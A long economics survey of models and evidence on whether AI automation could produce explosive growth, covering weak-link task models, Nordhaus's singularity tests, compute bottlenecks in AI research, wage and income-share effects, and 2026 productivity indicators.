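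In both simulations most of the gain comes late. If σ is 0.3 and machines supply unlimited amounts of the tasks that make up 95% of costs, the formula for an unlimited input gives output 3.6 times as high. The multiple rises to 7 at 99% of costs and 19 at 99.9%. These figures don't count the people who move to the remaining tasks. Growth can therefore explode even with σ well below one, but only once firms have automated nearly everything.

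Whether growth explodes depends on the strength of the feedback, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ. When total output grows 1%, the resulting ideas and automation raise output per person by Φ%. If Φ is below one, each round of feedback adds less than the last, and growth settles at a steady rate. The slow simulation has a Φ of 0.95. With population growing 1% a year, growth in output per person would eventually settle at 0.95% ÷ 0.05, or 19% a year, but it would approach that rate extremely slowly. The fast simulation has a Φ of 2.06, so growth accelerates without limit.

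Jones and Tonetti also give an approximation that links Φ to the data:

Φ ≈ (people's rate of improvement + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ growth of total output

For private business, Φ is (0.5 + 1.7 ÷ 0.7) ÷ 3, or 0.98. With the same inputs, Φ passes one when σ is about 0.32, barely above the assumed 0.3, and reaches 1.3 when σ is 0.5. Nobody can measure σ accurately enough to tell 0.30 from 0.32, so we can't use the model to determine whether growth would explode even if automation continued at its historical pace.

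The paper's conclusions about timing are firmer. A rough formula estimates the years until an explosion as 1 ÷ ((Φ − 1) × initial growth). With Φ at 1.3 and growth at 2%, that is 167 years. In the slow simulation, the paths with full and incomplete automation are indistinguishable for 75 years. For the fast simulation, the formula gives 23 years, but the full model gives about 40 because it includes the weak links that slow the process.

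Those 40 years start in 2020, when growth in the fast simulation is already 4.2%, about twice the real rate. If the economy began to behave like the computer industry only now, the same path would lead to an explosion in the mid-2060s.

### How soon automation could come

Critics of the weak-links view mostly accept its arithmetic but dispute its data and assumptions. Bayesian Investor, an investment blog, predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. It argues that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to apply what they had learned in one task to others, and that Jones's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, are too old to show the effect. As evidence, it cites a chart by the research group METR that shows AI completing increasingly long tasks. It expects robots to match a typical human at general physical work around the end of this decade.

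Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some jobs for decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these jobs that economic growth depends on.

That would require much faster automation than in the past. If the share of tasks done by people fell from 19% in 2023 to 1% in 2030, firms would have to automate about a third of the remaining human tasks every year. The historical rate is 1.7% in private business and 4.2% in the computer industry. AI may well become capable of the work that quickly, but firms also have to build the robots, install them and reorganise around them. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after the American defence research agency DARPA held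 a robot-car race in 2005.

The fast simulation partly answers this criticism, since it allows for a sharp break with history. But its automation rate is still far below what Bayesian Investor expects. The blog says that putting its own assumptions into Jones's model would produce its growth forecast, but it doesn't run the model to check.

Bayesian Investor attributes nearly all of its disagreement with Jones to when capable robots will arrive. Timing seems to explain less of the disagreement among experts more generally. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) finds that experts' forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will progress.

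### Reorganising around what is scarce

A different objection is that people will work hardest on whatever holds output back. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that in Jones and Tonetti's model a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task by the same percentage. In reality, a scarce task becomes expensive, and anyone who finds a way to do it cheaply, or to do without it, can make a fortune.

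The model omits inventors' incentive to remove bottlenecks, but the historical data partly make up for this. Inventors had the same incentive between 1950 and 2023, so the measured automation rate already reflects their efforts. The omission matters more if AI makes such efforts more productive than they used to be, or if ChatGPT's task lists missed much of the past reorganisation.

Jones and Tonetti treat each new way of producing something as a new procedure for an old task, as when farmers went from tilling by hand to using an ox and then a satellite-guided tractor. In their equations, a better procedure has the same effect as a more productive machine or worker. They also tried a version in which new products require new tasks, and they say it was much more complicated but gave many of the same predictions.

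Coey suggests that the model should include digital workers, AI systems that firms can add by investing and that do the same tasks as people. Under this treatment, a digital worker is just another machine, so adding one would speed up growth only if it were good at tasks that existing machines do badly. That may be true of today's AI agents, but the effect on growth would again depend on how quickly automation spreads.

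Coey also doubts that AI will leave the process of research unchanged. With the values that Jones and Tonetti use, each time the stock of ideas doubles, researchers need eight times the resources to keep it growing at the same rate. If AI made earlier work easier to find and combine, so that they needed only four times the resources, Φ in the slow simulation would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, and growth would eventually explode. By the rough timing formula, the explosion would still be more than a century away. A much earlier date would require faster automation as well.

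AI research might provide it, because AI can help improve AI. Coey notes that the model can't represent this separately, since it doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas. In the model, a better algorithm speeds up research only by raising the output of the whole economy, but in an AI laboratory it can speed up the next experiment directly.

Coey's remaining objection is that people and machines often do a task together. If AI makes a teacher or an electrician more productive, the weak link gets stronger even without automation. In Jones and Tonetti's accounts, a computer never improves a person's work within a task. They would split the electrician's job into parts and count the planning, say, as automated. For past data, the two approaches may differ mostly in labels. The difference matters for forecasts because help with the hardest human tasks could speed up growth long before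 machines can take those tasks over. Coey admits that suggesting such extensions is far easier than building a model with them.

### Limits other than labour

Bayesian Investor argues that σ will stop mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour, and expects energy to be among the next limits. But the formula for an unlimited input applies whichever input is scarce. If machines supplied unlimited amounts of everything except energy, and energy made up 5% of costs and stayed fixed in supply, a σ of 0.3 would cap output at 3.6 times its current level. At 30% growth a year, the economy would reach that cap in about five years.

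After that, growth would depend on how fast machines could build power stations. They could presumably build a great many, but Conversable Economist gives examples of limits that are harder to overcome. AI can't create more land or natural resources, and organisations and governments may take a long time to adapt.

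## Growth when computing can replace labour

When the elasticity of substitution (σ) is above one, a shortage of another input can't limit output permanently, because firms can use more computing instead. Nordhaus models the effects on growth and wages with only two inputs, information capital and labour, where labour stands for everything that isn't information.

### A model with two inputs

Output Y depends on the workforce L and on effective capital, which is the number of machines K multiplied by the productivity of each machine, A:

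Y = F(A × K, L)

People save a fixed fraction s of output and invest it in new machines, while a fraction δ of the old ones wears out each year:

yearly change in K = s × Y − δ × K

Technical progress raises A and nothing else. If capital's share of income is α and the workforce grows at rate n, growth accounting gives:

growth of Y = α × (growth of A + s × Y/K − δ) + (1 − α) × n

The term s × Y/K − δ is the growth of the capital stock. With a CES production function, income divides like this:

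capital's income ÷ labour's income = a constant × (A × K ÷ L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

If σ is one, the exponent is zero and α never changes. Output growth then settles at n + α ÷ (1 − α) × the growth rate of A, which is 5% a year if capital's share of income is one third, A grows 10% a year and the workforce is constant. If σ is below one, capital's share tends to zero and output eventually grows no faster than the workforce. If σ is above one, capital's share tends to one as effective capital outgrows labour.

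The shift is slow when σ is only slightly above one. When σ is 1.25, capital's income relative to labour's is proportional to effective capital per worker raised to the power 0.2. Capital's share rises from a third to 80% only if this ratio rises eightfold, which requires a 33,000-fold rise in effective capital per worker.

Once capital earns nearly all income, output is proportional to effective capital and grows at this rate:

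growth of A + s × Y/K − δ

From here on, growth keeps rising. If A grows 10% a year, so does Y/K, and saving the same fraction of output increases the number of machines by a larger percentage each year. Suppose people save 20% of output, 10% of machines wear out each year, and a year's output starts at half the value of the capital stock. Output growth starts at 10% a year and reaches 27% a year after ten years, 74% after twenty and 201% after thirty.

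Nordhaus ran a simulation with a constant workforce, 10% yearly progress and a σ of 1.25. After about 70 years, growth exceeds 200% a year, the top of his chart. With slower progress, growth takes off much later.

The starting share also matters. Computing equipment now earns about 3% of income. If its price fell 10% a year relative to other inputs and σ were 1.25, it would take about 130 years to account for half of all costs. If the price fell 35% a year, the long-run rate for raw computation, it would take about 30 years.

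### Wages soar while labour's share shrinks

In this model the wage is proportional to (Y ÷ L)^(1/σ), so wage growth equals growth in output per worker divided by σ. In the simulation, wages grow four fifths as fast as output, and their growth rate reaches 200% a year in year 80, while labour's share of income falls towards zero. The table applies the same formula to an economy in which labour starts with 65% of income.

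| Output per worker | Wages, σ = 1.25 | Labour's share, σ = 1.25 | Wages, σ = 5 | Labour's share, σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 6 times | 41% | 1.6 times | 10% |
| 100 times | 40 times | 26% | 2.5 times | 1.6% |
| 1,000 times | 251 times | 16% | 4 times | 0.3% |

Workers therefore do very well if the elasticity of substitution between computing and labour is only slightly above one. If the two were perfect substitutes, wages wouldn't rise at all, however rich the economy became.

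The outcome also differs between workers. Nordhaus considers a case in which unskilled workers are perfect substitutes for information capital and skilled workers are not. Unskilled wages then fall in step with the price of computing, while skilled wages rise sharply. He compares the unskilled with the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, who could add several columns of figures at once and were at a premium until calculating machines arrived. If machines instead replaced doctors and teachers first, those professionals would have to move into the remaining manual jobs, and workers would end up more equal.

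Nordhaus also writes that the return on capital would fall to zero as growth accelerated, but his equations imply the opposite. When output is proportional to effective capital, each machine produces 10% more every year, so the return from owning one keeps rising.

### When output becomes infinite

The growth rate in the simulation rises without limit, but output is finite in every year. Aghion, Jones and Jones call this a Type I explosion in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense.

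Nordhaus's model can't produce a Type II explosion because A grows 10% a year whatever happens to output. Such an explosion needs feedback, so that a larger economy or better technology speeds up research. Suppose the growth rate of ideas is proportional to the stock of ideas and starts at 2% a year. The first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5 and the third 6.25, so infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years.

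Aghion and colleagues get this result in an economy where machines do all the research. More capital produces more ideas, better ideas raise output, and part of the output becomes more capital. They also show that some tasks can stay human if σ between tasks is one. Output then becomes infinite at a finite date if:

[q ÷ (1 − α)] × [β ÷ (1 − φ)] > 1

Here α is the share of production tasks that machines do, β is the share of research tasks they do, and q is the percentage by which 1% more ideas raises output directly. The last term, φ, is the percentage by which 1% more existing ideas raises the number of new ones found each year. The first bracket gives the long-run rise in capital from 1% more ideas, and the second gives the rise in ideas from 1% more capital. If their product is above one, each trip around the loop adds more than the last. (The published proof had a faulty final step,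 which the economist Philip Trammell corrected. The result stands.)

How much automation this takes depends on whether ideas get harder to find. If q is one and machines do the same share of tasks in production and research, that share has to be above a third when φ is 0.5 and above three quarters when φ is −2. The second value matches the eightfold rise in research effort that Jones and Tonetti assume for each doubling of ideas.

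If σ between tasks is below one, as in Jones and Tonetti's simulations, tasks that always need people rule out an explosion of either type. If σ is above one in research, an explosion needs no further automation, because firms can expand research by accumulating capital.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, objects that models like these treat all growth faster than exponential as if it led to infinity. If technology A improves at a rate f(A) that depends only on its level, the time it takes to become infinite is:

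time to infinity = the integral of 1 ÷ f(A), from today's A upwards

The integral is finite for f(A) = A² but infinite for f(A) = A × log A. In the second case, A grows as the exponential of an exponential without ever reaching a singularity. The growth path in the later years of Nordhaus's simulation has much the same shape.

Ord's main point about AI systems that design their successors is that a singularity requires the time for one round of feedback to shrink towards zero. This requirement would be hard for the whole economy to meet. In the example that starts at 2% growth, the tenth doubling takes 18 days and the twentieth takes 25 minutes, whereas a data centre now takes at least a year and a half to build. Such a curve could still accurately describe several doublings before it stopped fitting.

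Aghion and colleagues raise a further doubt about incentives. If each invention displaced the previous one almost immediately, nobody would earn much from inventing, and any research step that still needed people would lose its funding.

### Why consumer demand alone can't cause an explosion

People could also respond to cheap computing as consumers, by spending more of their income on it. Nordhaus models an economy that makes two goods, information and handicrafts, from a single common input. Consumption per unit of input grows at this rate:

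information's share of spending × its productivity growth + handicrafts' share × their productivity growth

If σ between the two goods is above one, spending moves to information as it gets cheaper, and total growth rises towards the growth rate of the information sector. If productivity in that sector grows 10% a year, total growth can't exceed 10%, because cheap information doesn't help produce more of the common input in the model. Growth also rises slowly. In the earlier example with a σ of 1.25, computers' share of consumption rises from 2.0% to 2.6% in ten years, which raises annual growth by only 0.06 percentage points.

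To find out how consumers behave, Nordhaus uses 89 categories of American spending, from owner-occupied housing to food eaten on farms. He regresses the change in each category's share of spending on the change in its relative price. A positive coefficient means σ is below one. For 1929–2012 the coefficient is 0.44, so a category whose relative price fell 10% typically lost between 4% and 5% of its share. Only 48 categories have data for the whole period. Pooling shorter periods gives 0.19. Both estimates are only just statistically significant. Nordhaus estimates that the shift in spending towards slowly improving goods has reduced consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

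More recent data, for 1990–2013, are less clear. The coefficient is −0.17, which means goods that became cheaper gained share, though this could be chance. The test also assumes that rising incomes don't systematically shift demand towards goods that are becoming more expensive. If people want more health care as they get richer, and its price rises for unrelated reasons, the regression will understate their willingness to substitute.

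### What computing is made from

The two-input model also assumes that people can turn any kind of output into machines at a fixed rate. Real computing capacity takes chips, electricity, land and research, and some of these may be hard to expand. Suppose an input in fixed supply accounts for a fraction x of the cost of building computing capacity, and σ between it and the other ingredients is one. The capital stock then grows only 1 − x times as fast as output, and growth settles at a constant rate instead of rising for ever:

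long-run growth of output = growth of A ÷ x

If A grows 10% a year, output grows 40% a year when x is a quarter and 20% when x is a half. If the fixed input is harder to replace than in these examples, the number of machines eventually stops growing, and output growth falls back to 10%. Growth can therefore accelerate without limit only if σ is above one both in making computers and in using them.

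Nordhaus answers the objection about energy by pointing to how much more efficient computers have become. ENIAC, a 1940s computer, used about 55 watts for each calculation per second, whereas a desktop machine now does 10 trillion a second on 75 watts. Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and Software*, cite an estimate that the energy needed per computation has halved every 18 months for 60 years. At that pace, a fixed supply of electricity would power 100 times as much computing after ten years. But physics sets a minimum energy for each operation, so the improvement must eventually end.

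More efficient chips also barely reduce the energy needed to smelt steel or move freight. Aghion and colleagues point out that computing speeds have risen about 100-billion-fold since the Second World War, while power stations have become only modestly more efficient. This is partly because thermodynamics limits how much of a fuel's heat an engine can turn into work. An estimate of σ between computing and labour does not measure how easily computing could replace energy.

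The simulation assumes 10% yearly progress without any research, but in reality engineers have to design better chips and programs. If AI could do that work, computing would help to improve itself.

### Do computing and researchers replace each other in AI research?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether AI could improve itself at an accelerating pace while the number of chips stayed the same. AI research uses both thinking and computing, because researchers have to run experiments to test new ideas. If σ between the two is below one, a fixed number of chips limits research however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require φ, the effect of existing ideas on finding new ones, to be above one. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone would then have been enough to cause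 an explosion. If σ is above one, an explosion requires only the much weaker condition that φ + λ be above one, where λ is below one to the extent that researchers duplicate each other's work.

They estimate σ in two ways, both of which compare computing per employee with wages relative to the price of computing. The data are 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

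| | Ordinary computing | Experiments near the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers combine with their own work | computing for research | experiments as large as the leading models |
| Price of that input relative to wages | fell sharply | rose |
| Estimated σ | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Implication | substitutes | strong complements |

σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two answers differ because the leading AI models grew faster than computing prices fell, so an experiment on the scale of the latest model became more expensive even as a calculation of fixed size became cheaper.

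Neither estimate is reliable. Laboratories don't publish how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assume that it is always a third of what they use to train models, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant. Once the second regression controls for training compute, the only variation left to explain is in the number of employees, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate is probably too high, because the regression attributes all the growth in computing per employee to falling prices, when laboratories also bought more because they found that larger models worked better.

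Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, shows that AI research could accelerate even with a σ below one between research tasks, if AI keeps taking over more of those tasks. The computing AI needs for tasks it already does and the share of tasks that only people can do must both fall fast enough. Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return to research that must be above one. With a σ of 0.61, the central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for the spread to new tasks, but both ranges extend well below one. Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability, and it may be too favourable because the model leaves out the computing needed for experiments, which is the bottleneck in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate.

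Aghion and colleagues separate thinking tasks from physical ones and find that, if physical tasks are essential, even unlimited intelligence would have only a modest direct effect on production. Output would then reach a singularity only if AI also kept finding ways to do physical work better.

### Models with compute as a separate input

Some recent models track computing separately instead of counting it as one kind of capital. Growiec and colleagues divide production into hardware, which performs physical actions, and software, which supplies the instructions:

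output = F(physical labour + physical capital, A × (human thinking + algorithm quality × compute))

Compute appears twice in this model, since chips are part of physical capital and also limit how many programs can run. Hardware and software are complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.83. Human thinking and computer programs have also been complements so far, but they become substitutes once AI can do every thinking task. Software then grows as fast as compute, because copying a program costs almost nothing, and compute becomes the scarce input. Hardware's share of income tends to one and labour's to zero. Wages stay constant if AI replaces people perfectly, and otherwise they grow more slowly than output.

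Growiec and colleagues expect the economy to grow about as fast as compute, which they put at 20–30% a year. They extrapolate this rate from past computing growth, and their model's results are much less certain because they depend heavily on σ. With their σ of 0.83, unlimited software would multiply the output from a given amount of hardware by about 61. With a σ of 0.6, which they cite as the usual estimate for capital and labour, output would rise only 3.4-fold.

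Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes in more detail how firms produce computing. Investment pays for chips, chip factories and data centres, and for research on hardware and algorithms. The computing used to train AI determines which tasks it can do, and the computing used to run it determines how many "digital workers" are available to do them. The model includes limits on energy, the costs of expanding quickly and, optionally, an input in fixed supply, such as land. It leaves out technical progress unrelated to AI.

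*GATE* solves for the investment plan that is best for consumers and does not model markets, so its main results are paths for output, investment and automation rather than wages or income shares. Its structure still has implications for both. According to Tadepalli, its standard σ between tasks is 0.61, so people who still do essential tasks should become scarcer and better paid as AI takes over the rest. In one version of the model, displaced workers move into those tasks, which would hold wages down. In another, they leave the workforce permanently. Once AI can do every task, wages could not rise above the cost of a digital worker. Compute's share of income would presumably rise with automation, unless land or energy became the scarce input and its share rose instead.

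The clearest predictions about wages come from Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*. He assumes that AI can do any kind of work if it has enough compute, and that compute grows without limit. Firms then automate all the work that growth depends on, such as producing energy and food. People may keep other work, perhaps in the arts or hospitality. Compute and labour, which used to multiply each other's effect on output, now simply add up:

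output = value of a unit of compute × (compute + the compute that workers save) + output of work left to people

A worker can't earn more than it would cost to do the same job with compute. If an hour of bookkeeping takes two chip-hours worth $5 each, no bookkeeper earns more than $10 an hour. Average wages are higher than before AI, but they stop rising while output keeps growing with compute. Compute's share of income approaches 100%.

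The price of compute also stops falling in this model, because each additional unit always adds the same amount to output.

Restrepo finds no singularity, even when AI does all the science. This is largely because he assumes that compute grows at a given rate that doesn't depend on output. In Aghion and colleagues' model, higher output pays for more machines, which raise output further.

His figures also indicate roughly how far away this economy is. He cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that all the world's computers could perform about 10²¹ as of 2023. Eight billion brains would then have 80,000 to 8 million times the capacity of those computers. In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income can't exceed the brains' share of the combined capacity of brains and computers. If compute doubled every year from its 2023 level, that limit would fall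 to one half after 16 to 23 years.

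## Spending on computing as a test for explosive growth

If computing is going to replace most other inputs, its share of income has to rise, and the rise should begin well before total output accelerates. Spending on computing could therefore be an early sign of explosive growth. But spending also rises when chips are scarce, so the share is informative only alongside the price of computing.

### What gradual growth, explosive growth and a shortage predict

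The table assumes that gradual growth goes with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of one or less, and explosive growth with a σ above one.

| | Gradual growth | Explosive growth | Temporary shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of using computing | keeps falling | keeps falling | rises, then drops back |
| Quantity of computing in use | grows, but no more than enough to offset the lower price | grows by more than enough to offset the lower price | grows only as fast as new chips and data centres arrive |
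| Computing's share of income | flat or falling | rises for decades | rises, then drops back within a few years |
| Investment in computing as a share of output | flat or falling | keeps rising | rises after a delay, then falls |
| Growth in output per hour | stays near 2% a year | rises from one decade to the next | hardly changes |

Neither a falling price of computing nor a rapid rise in its use helps distinguish gradual from explosive growth. If the relative price of computing falls 35% a year, firms rapidly increase their relative use of it in both cases, by 47% a year when σ is 0.9 and by 71% when σ is 1.25.

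Computing's share of income does differ between the two, but it also rises in a shortage. Suppose it goes from 3% to 4% in a year while total income stays the same. Firms are using twice as much computing if rents fell by a third, but the same amount if rents rose by a third.

Productivity growth should eventually settle the question, but it responds late. If σ is 1.25 and computing's relative price falls 10% a year, computing's share would grow from 3% to 3.9% in a decade. Good data should reveal that increase of almost a third, but computing's contribution to annual growth would rise by only 0.1 percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from normal fluctuations.

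A shortage can also be the first stage of explosive growth. If AI suddenly became able to do much more work, demand for chips would outrun supply and rents would rise. The rise in rents during 2026 therefore fits the last column but does not rule out the middle one. Builders need 18 to 36 months to finish a data centre, so it will be more useful to see whether computing keeps its larger share of income after new data centres have opened and rents have fallen.

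### Nordhaus's six tests

Nordhaus derived six tests from his model of information capital and labour and applied them to American data in the 2017 revision of his paper. He counts growth of 20% a year as a singularity.

| What should happen before a singularity | What the data showed | Verdict | Time to 20% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour is above one | estimates on both sides of one | ambiguous | none given |
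| Productivity growth rises | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | negative | none given |
| Capital's share of income rises | up about 0.2 points a year since 1990 and almost 0.5 since 2000 | positive | about 100 years |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | the ratio fell 0.5% a year in 1960–1990, 1.2% in 1990–2000 and 0.2% in 2000–2012 | negative | none given |
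| Information capital's share of all private capital rises | 4.6% in 1960, 9.1% in 1990, 10.1% in 2012 | positive | over 100 years |
| Unmeasured progress in computing raises TFP growth in other industries | no general acceleration in 1987–2014 | negative | none given |

The figures for information capital combine information-processing equipment with intellectual property such as software and research. The equipment part shrank from 4.5% to 3.7% after 1990.

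Nordhaus projects that information capital's share would reach 80% around 2150 if it kept growing at its average rate since 1960, about 1.5% a year. At the slower rate since 1990, it would take more than 400 years. Both dates are probably too late, because he measures the value of assets rather than the income they earn. Computers lose value quickly, so they have to earn far more per dollar than buildings do, and their share of income would reach 80% sooner.

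The capital-output test is harder to interpret than the table suggests. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) leaves out this test because it is unclear which way the ratio should move. The ratio may rise at first, if some kinds of capital accumulate before automation raises output much, but it should eventually fall as each unit of capital produces more and more.

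Much of the disagreement comes from measuring capital in different units. In Nordhaus's model with a σ of 1.25, the ratio of quality-corrected capital to output grows 80-fold while capital's share of income rises from a third to 80%. The ratio can then only triple before it levels off. If you count machines without correcting for quality, the ratio eventually falls, because every machine produces 10% more each year. The official statistics correct for quality, though imperfectly, so a falling ratio between 1960 and 2012 is evidence against a singularity in those years.

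The last test addresses the view, which Nordhaus attributes to Google's chief economist Hal Varian, that productivity is soaring but the statistics miss it. If better computers let an airline fill its planes more efficiently, and statisticians overlook the improvement in the computers, the airline seems to be getting more output from the same inputs, so its TFP growth jumps. From 1987 to 2014, TFP grew 7.6% a year in computers and electronics and 2.7% in air transport, the next highest. Of the 33 other industries and groups of industries in the table, 14 had faster TFP growth after 2000 and 19 had slower growth.

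This method can't detect unmeasured improvements in what households buy. Nordhaus argues that these matter little, because consumers' purchases of information technology equal about 2.5% of GDP. He writes that even if official figures understated productivity growth for these products by ten percentage points a year, the error for the whole economy would be 0.025% a year. But 2.5% of ten points is 0.25 points, ten times his figure. An error of that size is noticeable next to TFP growth of 1%, though still far below explosive growth.

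### The date of 2100

In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80%. He extends the recent trend in the American share, a rise of 0.47 percentage points a year, and finds that it reaches 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. At that rate the share rises about 40 points in 85 years, which implies that it was about 40% in 2015.

The date is much less certain than that. The regression includes one trend for the whole period from 1948 and a second that starts in 2000. In regressions of this kind the second trend usually adds to the first, so the share was probably rising 0.45 points a year in the whole economy and 0.32 in nonfarm business. At those rates it would reach 80% in about 2105 and 2140, respectively. If the second trend starts in 1990 instead, the slope for the whole economy drops to 0.16 points a year, and the share would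 take 250 years to reach 80%.

The article published in 2021 has the same six tests. *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), a blog post that reprints the article's opening pages, includes the conclusion that the singularity is not near, which Nordhaus by then called "tentative". Some of the evidence was old when the article came out, such as the capital stock spreadsheet that Nordhaus (2021) deposited with it, which dates from June 2014.

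Newer figures have stayed close to the line so far. In Jones and Tonetti's data for private business, capital's share rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, or 0.39 points a year. At that pace, it would reach 80% around 2120.

### The readings in 2026

Recent figures show no acceleration in American productivity growth. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the past two years. Fortune (2026) reported in May that productivity growth had also slowed in the first quarter.

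RAND, an American research organisation, warns that a temporary surge in investment can also raise output per hour without any underlying improvement in innovation, and prefers total factor productivity (TFP) as a sign of lasting change. The current surge in AI investment may be having this effect. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* compares the recent divergence between labour productivity and TFP with a similar one in the 1990s, which appeared before the full benefits of that technology boom were clear. The bank's economists are cautiously optimistic about growth, but a repeat of the 1990s would raise annual growth by only one percentage point for about a decade.

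Employee pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to the International Business Times article *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). That puts 2026 on course to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929.

Besides profit, the other 50.4% includes taxes on production, the earnings of self-employed people, the rental value of owner-occupied homes and depreciation, so it can't be compared directly with Nordhaus's 40%. Nordhaus regards his estimate of the rise in capital's share as an upper bound, because analysts suspect that housing and measurement problems explain much of the rise.

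When firms put more of their money into chips during an AI boom and less into longer-lasting assets such as buildings, depreciation rises and more of the country's income must be spent on replacing capital. Labour's share then falls even if the owners of capital are no better off. The high chip rents of 2026 would lower it further.

Capital's share of income is a poor stand-in for computing's share. Between 2000 and 2023, capital's share of private business income rose by nine percentage points, while the share earned by computing equipment fell from 4.3% to 3.0%. Software can explain some of the increase, but treating all nine points as a sign of computers taking over the economy would be badly misleading.

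The Stanford tracker gives the most systematic update on information capital. It keeps three of Nordhaus's tests (productivity growth, capital's share and information capital's share) and has twelve indicators in all. These were the readings on 1 July 2026:

| Evidence of explosive growth | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |
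| Mild | information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research; real interest rates; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | growth in output; growth in TFP; growth in output per hour; growth in energy use; two measures of capital's share along whole supply chains |

The main change since Nordhaus wrote has been in equipment. Its share fell between 1990 and 2012 but has now recovered to levels last seen in the early 2000s.

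Real interest rates are on the list because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them higher interest. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated them neutral in an earlier version of the tracker. Higher rates could equally come from companies borrowing heavily to build data centres, whether or not the data centres pay off.

The supply-chain measures give the share of each dollar spent on a product that goes to owners of capital rather than to workers, counting every supplier involved. A share of 100% for electronics would mean machines were making machines without human labour, which is the feedback that explosive growth needs. The actual share is flat or slightly falling.

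An indicator that was already rising before 2010 and kept rising can be rated "strong" even if AI has had no effect on it. For each indicator, the economists fit a trend to data up to 2019, then simulate many possible futures in which the trend stays at its 2010 level. A reading above 95% of the simulations counts as strong, and one between 80% and 95% as mild. According to the tracker's notes, both strong indicators are continuing their historical upward trends. The economists see no decisive evidence of a transformation.

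### Why the income share and the rental price belong together

Nordhaus mostly judges each indicator by itself. Bontadini and colleagues instead propose watching two at once, the share of income that AI capital earns and the change in its rental price. A standard equation connects them:

log (AI capital's income ÷ labour's income) = constant + (σ − 1) × log (wage ÷ rental price of AI capital)

Suppose the rental price of AI capital falls 40% relative to wages, and AI capital's income rises 10% relative to labour's. If nothing else has changed, σ is about 1.2. Income data alone aren't enough to calculate this, because AI capital's share of income can also rise in a shortage. A shortage raises the rental price, and if σ is below one, the share rises because users find AI capital hard to do without. The same rise in the share would then be evidence that σ is below one, not above it.

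The price alone is no better a test. A falling price shows that the companies producing AI are improving faster than the rest of the economy, but not how their customers respond. Bontadini and colleagues sketch three paths for the price of AI services up to 2031, with falls of 24.5%, 38.5% and 57.8% a year. The speed of the fall determines how fast AI capital's income changes relative to labour's, but whether it rises or falls depends on σ. After five years of the fastest fall, this ratio would be 2.4 times as high if σ were 1.2, but less than half as high if σ were 0.8.

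The test works only if both indicators are accurate. If an official index recorded a price fall of only 10% in the first example, instead of the true 40%, the estimate of σ would be 1.9 instead of 1.2, and the economy would seem much closer to explosive growth than it was. On the income side, the accounts treat cloud payments as ordinary purchases, which hides AI capital in the industries that use it.

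Early estimates of σ can also be too low, because prices can fall for years before income shares respond. A firm can't get much from AI until it has reorganised jobs, suppliers and incentives around it, and Bontadini and colleagues stress that this takes investment that hardly appears in any accounts. An estimate below one in the first years of a technology is therefore weak evidence that σ will stay below one.

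Even perfect data on AI's price and its share of income would not measure its effect on output. If AI becomes cheap and widely used, but only in tasks that weren't limiting production, both indicators may change a lot while growth does not. Productivity growth is therefore still needed as a third indicator.

### False alarms

The late 1990s are the best available test of the method. Computing got cheaper unusually fast, firms bought so much more of it that spending on it rose as a share of income, investment boomed, and productivity growth picked up. Every row of the first table pointed to explosive growth. The share started to fall after 2000, and productivity growth slowed a few years later. An analyst in 1999 would have had to wait five to ten years to find out that the signal was wrong.

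Investment is the least reliable of the indicators, because it depends on what buyers believe. Bontadini and colleagues suggest that share prices and announced plans for data centres carry information about future gains. They do, but only through expectations, which were far too high in 2000 and may be too high now. If investors in AI are mistaken, investment as a share of output will look the same as it would before an explosion, until they stop investing. Income from customers is better evidence, and in 2025 worldwide revenue from AI software and services was less than half of spending on AI chips.

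The national figures may also reflect little beyond the few firms that make most of the world's investment in leading AI models. According to Bontadini and colleagues, the industries that produce software make up about 6% of the American nonfarm economy but contributed over 40% of the acceleration in TFP growth since 2017. They address this by analyzing software producers separately from the rest of the economy.

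This concentration is misleading for somebody who wants to know how far AI has spread. But if AI is going to speed up its own development, the effect should appear first in software companies, and averaging them with restaurants and hospitals would hide it. It makes sense to watch both groups and to expect explosive growth in software well before it reaches the rest.

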